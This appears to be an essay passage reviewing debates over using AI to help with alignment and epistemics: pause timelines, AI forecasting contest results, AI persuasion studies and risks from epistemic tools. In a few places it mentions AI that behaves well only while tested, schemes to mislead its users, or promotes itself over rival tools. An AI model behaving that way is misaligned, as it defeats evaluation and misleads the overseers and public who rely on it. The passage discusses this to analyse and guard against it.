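The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much difference this would make. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median forecasts, which are very uncertain:

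| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Because other research continued in the meantime, the group estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. A two-week wait for every new model delays them more, since it slows every round of the loop.

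Lifland welcomes the wait but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI help, and calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous". If he is right, two or four weeks of extra time is far too little.

### Alignment first

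Other critics think the plan has the order wrong. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". In their view, plans like this one assume that AI will eventually solve alignment, but don't explain how people could trust the AI before then.

As of early 2024, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter humans. This would probably require a long global pause in AI development.

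Yudkowsky also doubts that people could judge an AI system's answers. He points out that effective altruists could not decide in ten years whether he or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was right, even though both were honest humans. AI systems, he argues, would be more like aliens and might be lying.

Carlsmith replies that an assistant does not need to be a superintelligence, and that people can check much of its work by experiment. He doubts that governments will agree to a long pause, so he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help before seriously trying it. Even a failed attempt could produce evidence of danger that persuades people to stop.

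The two sides disagree about how much experiments can show. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over if it had a real chance. Carlsmith answers that people routinely predict behaviour they have not tested. For example, he could be confident that an acquaintance would not stab him if handed a knife, without ever having tried it. But people know a great deal about other humans. They would have much less to go on with a new kind of mind, particularly one that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

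Critics also say that aligning a superintelligence requires a deep understanding of minds and values, which experiments alone cannot provide. Carlsmith agrees that deep understanding is necessary but points out that experiments can test theories. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, and physicists could check its predictions. This is a good reply for theories that people can test in time, but it doesn't help with those they can test only by building the dangerous system.

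### Does the model fit the world?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, thinks the categories in its model describe how people currently argue about the subject better than they describe how future AI will behave. Sorting objections into evaluation failures, sabotage and dangerous options may help people talk to each other, but it may not cover the ways the plan would fail.

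Wentworth accepts a single scale of capability as a simplification, but finds the safety range unclear. A company might be able to deploy a system safely if it did everything right, but be unlikely to do so. He also argues that most work would affect both the frontier and the range, so treating them separately may be misleading. Every developer also has its own frontier and range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

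Carlsmith concedes that his series may be too tied to the existing debate. He says that his earlier essay mentions many of these complications and that he left them out of the model to keep it simple. He still finds it natural to think that risk grows with capability and that safety has to keep up, and he asks what mistakes the simplification causes.

The number of developers probably affects whether safety can stay ahead of capability. In the model, a single developer can succeed by keeping its frontier capabilities within the range its safety research covers. In a race, a careful company can do this and still suffer from a rival's mistake, unless its safety research spreads to the rival or the two agree to slow down.

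### Making society wiser instead

*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, puts much more weight on such agreements. It suggests that a large improvement in collective reasoning and coordination might deserve a higher priority than technical alignment. Like Finnveden, its author thinks that almost nobody wants a catastrophe, so a society that reasoned and cooperated well enough could avoid destroying itself and could put off the alignment problem for as long as it needed to.

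Carlsmith's framework includes this under "backdrop capacity", which covers a civilisation's wealth, health, institutions, wisdom and general quality of thinking. He expects AI to improve these in many ways if there is time, but doubts that people working on safety should focus on them, because their effect on the risk of losing control of AI is too diffuse.

One commenter on the post doubts that any level of wisdom would remove the danger for good, since new problems will keep appearing. The post's author agrees, and aims instead for a tipping point after which society can keep solving problems as they come. Another commenter points out that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to improve coordination enormously, but it made things both better and worse. The author expects current AI models to have mixed effects too, but thinks people could steer AI more easily because a few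 companies control it and their leaders worry more about causing extinction than the average head of a social media company worries about doing harm.

A third commenter asks what would stop AI from producing several well-coordinated factions that are peaceful internally but fight one another, each wrong about something important. The post acknowledges that some values conflict. For example, some people would accept a substantial risk of misaligned AI for medical advances that might come soon enough to save their families, and better reasoning would not necessarily change their minds.

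The author and Carlsmith disagree less than it first appears. The author thinks the tools would need to reach relatively few people for the most demanding uses, such as international coordination and oversight of AI companies, and that much of the benefit would come from helping powerful decision-makers understand their situation and cooperate. Carlsmith already counts such help as risk evaluation and capability restraint. He mainly doubts the broader hope of making everyone wiser, which would take longer and depend on far more people using the tools.

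## How well do the tools work, and how could they do harm?

Advice for decision-makers is worth having only if it is right. Forecasts are the easiest kind to check, because most can eventually be compared with what happened.

### A forecasting system for different ranges

Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought describes forecasting systems that would practice extensively on short-range questions but not at all on questions more than a year away. A system that practiced predicting the next day's news could develop intuitions that nobody could put into words. For events one to twelve months away, developers would tell different systems to use different strategies, check that they had done so, and train later systems on the reasoning that worked best. The systems forecasting these events could also consult the short-range forecasters, which would have long track records.

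Finnveden would also use the medium-range questions to find out which kinds of argument and AI help to rely on at longer range. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as that arguments from analogy tend to work badly. If a 100,000-word prompt gives good results and nobody knows why, nobody can tell whether it will still work at longer range.

He also suggests having testers make some AI advisers as subtly misleading as they can. If people using these advisers make terrible forecasts, they should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them too. Models trained only on text at least 3, 30 or even 300 years old would let researchers ask long-range questions whose answers they already know.

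### The contests of 2026

ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, coined the term "superforecasters". Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A forecaster's Brier score, *B*, is the average squared gap between each probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The published index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), after an adjustment for how hard the questions were. Someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

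In autumn 2026, Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* gave the superforecasters' score as 68.9 and the best specialised AI system's as 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence and combines the forecasts of several models.

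Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. The human forecasts also date from 2024, and the institute says its adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but this is a fair objection to saying that AI matches superforecasters at their best.

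It is also unclear where the accuracy comes from, because on the market questions entrants can see the market's own probability before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the results and found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 71 by copying it.

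This makes the comparison with humans fair but limits what we can conclude from it about usefulness, because a minister who wants to know whether a new AI system will be dangerous usually has no market price to start from.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. The site hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It then combines each side's answers into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

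| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither gap in 2026 is statistically significant. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but by summer only four did. Adding more bots made the team worse. All 274 together scored −12.08, because the weak bots moved the team's forecast away from the good bots' forecasts.

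The Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament, ranks people and bots together on about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, with the Cup still running, a bot called Laertes led with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports these standings but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, so his caution goes against his own interest.

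Forecasting bots may now stop improving. Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predicted that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because those events depend so much on chance. The 2026 results are consistent with that prediction. But even if a bot only equals a superforecaster, getting a forecast from it is far easier. One bot's forecast of whether colds would become half as common by 2040 took five minutes and cost $8.

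### Questions the contests leave out

That forecast also shows the limits of the evidence. One AI system gave a 7 per cent chance, another 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

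Astral Codex Ten also asked the systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. The blog's author, whose movement had put its money and energy into such a treaty, decided the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and admitted this was "a bad look". Finnveden's veil of ignorance was meant to prevent this reaction by having people accept the method before they know its results.

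Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if they take a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind superforecasters.

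Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning signs of an AI accident have a 50 per cent chance of appearing. The government passes a safety law 80 per cent of the time if they appear and 40 per cent of the time if they don't. An accident has a 20 per cent chance after warning signs and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, and the law doesn't change either risk. A perfect forecaster would still put the chance of an accident at 15 per cent if the law passes and about 9 per cent if it doesn't. The law looks harmful only because the government is more likely to pass it when the risk is already high.

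To find out what the law itself does, a forecaster has to hold the warning signs and everything else constant. AI systems can work through many more combinations of circumstances than people can, and Alexander says at least one company tries this. Nobody has measured how well it works. The institute is testing it in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real country.

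Forecasts of AI progress are also weak, and this subject matters more than most for the plans in this field. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year, and AI did solve one. One surprise proves little, but in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

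The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already publishes weekly AI forecasts of catastrophic risk, including how the risk would change if AI advanced faster. These forecasts combine long-range, conditional and AI-related questions, the kinds on which there is the least evidence that the systems are accurate. They may still be better than what officials have now, but accuracy in predicting next month's share prices is little reason to trust them.

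### Persuasion and fact-checking

A tool that gives people true information has to compete with tools that try to persuade them of anything, true or not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how persuasive AI and skilled humans are. In its experiments on political attitudes, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

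AI seems to win by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to a debater's pace and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

It is still unclear whether AI is better at arguing for the truth, which is the advantage Finnveden wants it to have. The experiments can't settle this because they did not compare true claims with false ones. In a separate analysis of the conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changing people's minds, and people who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the false claims at random. But in "web of lies", an older test that Finnveden cites, the models of the time were significantly better at persuading people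 of true things.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. One conversation probably matters little, but people talk to chatbots every week.

Software can check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, which no person could do. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system that picked out the claims and looked them up on the web. Getting people to believe a fact-checker is harder. The social network X deals with this in its Community Notes, which add context to posts, by publishing a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Their agreement is a reasonable sign that a note is fair, though both sides can make the same mistake. In 2025, X began letting AI systems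 write notes too.

Finnveden suggests a test that depends less on what users like. Evaluators could ask people questions about a topic after those people have discussed related matters with an AI system, then compare their answers with those of people who haven't. If the conversations systematically make the answers worse, the system is probably misleading people, even if it never tells an outright lie. The test needs questions with known answers, so it would work for crime statistics but not for ethics.

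### Philosophy

In philosophy, even the evaluators don't know the right answers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) asks what makes a conceptual clarification "actually clarifying rather than just satisfying". People are poor judges of the difference at the time, so training an AI system on what they find helpful could easily make it more persuasive instead of more accurate.

Suppose a system produces 100 philosophical arguments, of which 10 are sound. Reviewers are fairly good, and accept 9 of the 10 sound arguments and 27 of the 90 unsound ones. Three-quarters of the arguments they approve are therefore unsound. If developers train the next system on the approved arguments, it will learn mostly from convincing mistakes. A forecasting system trained this way would soon be making worse predictions than its rivals, but a philosophical system might seem wiser without being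 so.

Forethought credits the writer Wei Dai with raising this concern, as part of a case for the importance of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. If nobody can say what makes philosophical reasoning good, developers can't deliberately train AI to do it or tell whether they have succeeded. Judges in the 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy faced a small version of this problem, because they had to pick the best arguments without an answer key.

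People could make very large mistakes, such as handing over the future to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreating conscious ones. Neither mistake requires an AI system that seeks power, but a system that does could most easily mislead people on questions whose answers they can't check.

### When AI builds the tools

Forethought expects these problems to grow as AI takes over developing the tools. In 2024 the main limit was the quality of the models. By 2026 many useful tools were possible, and the main limit was that few people had put serious effort into building them. Once AI can do most of the design, programming and testing, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The main limits will then be compute, trust and ground truth. Human judgement can stand in for ground truth, but its relative cost will rise as everything else gets cheaper.

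The shortage of trust and ground truth also leads to the two risks that worry Forethought most. One is "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people away from the truth and nobody can tell. Using AI to judge the tools doesn't solve this problem, because someone must still show that the first judge's small errors shrink rather than grow with each round of training.

The other risk is "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted, so a mediocre tool that arrives early could be hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself and talks down its rivals. Someone with an agenda could also build a tool that only looks neutral. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. They will lose that advantage when building one takes mainly compute.

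Relying on AI makes both risks worse, because people may lose the habit of critical reasoning and become less able to notice when a tool is wrong. Harford points out that forecasting is also valuable for what people learn by doing it. Tetlock and others have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. People who pay $8 for a forecast instead of making their own don't get these benefits.

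Forethought's main proposed remedy for trust lock-in is openness. If outsiders can inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves, they can settle disputes about whether it deserves trust, and developers have less to gain by building a misleading one. Ideally, public-spirited organisations would build the tools, but they rarely have the most compute. They could instead test other people's tools and publish the results, which takes fewer resources.

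Audits would work well for forecasting tools and fairly well for fact-checking tools. In philosophy, an audit could catch a tool that flatters its owner or tells different people different things, but it couldn't show whether the tool's answers were right. Forethought has no clear solution to this problem. It suggests more research on how tools fail. It also suggests research on "self-play" training, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other, if anyone can find a version that plausibly leads towards the truth.

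The paper also encourages people to adopt good tools early, which seems to invite the lock-in it warns about. It argues that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and that it would be worse if the people who worry about lock-in stayed out. This argument is persuasive if the early tools are good enough to deserve the trust people place in them. A poor tool from a careful organisation could do the same damage as one from a careless organisation.

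### Who gains power

Accurate tools can also do harm if only a few people have them. Whoever has the best forecasts can turn them into money or political influence, and use that to stay ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access would not solve the problem, because the companies that supply persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for.

Coordination tools could help a small group more directly. A coup needs many people to act together, and each risks prison or death if the others hold back. An officer who would join a successful coup may stay loyal because he or she has no safe way to find out what the others will do. Private AI negotiators could sound out the officers, and secure monitoring could assure each one that the rest were keeping their promises. The secrecy that would let two states verify a treaty without exposing their data centres would also protect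 plotters.

Hadshar makes the opposite case in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a deliberately optimistic half-hour sketch. People who seize power have often needed to control information. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, an aspiring autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority for taking more power. Courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they would be more willing to resist. Hadshar accepts that a very strong executive could ignore the public or make a deal with powerful private interests, but asks why people who understood their situation would not have seen this coming and organised against it.

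The sketch also argues that many of the tools would not need wide adoption. Better investigative tools could help journalists expose a power grab, and good forecasts could help even if only influential people used them. Anyone can build such tools without waiting for a new law, so they might still work if governments and AI companies fail to act.

Narrow adoption can help or do harm, as Hadshar partly acknowledges. A forecasting system that only a few influential people use can help judges and reporters prevent a power grab, but it can also help people planning one. This is why Finnveden thinks that, if the tools become powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time. The companies will have them first, so this depends on their willingness to share.
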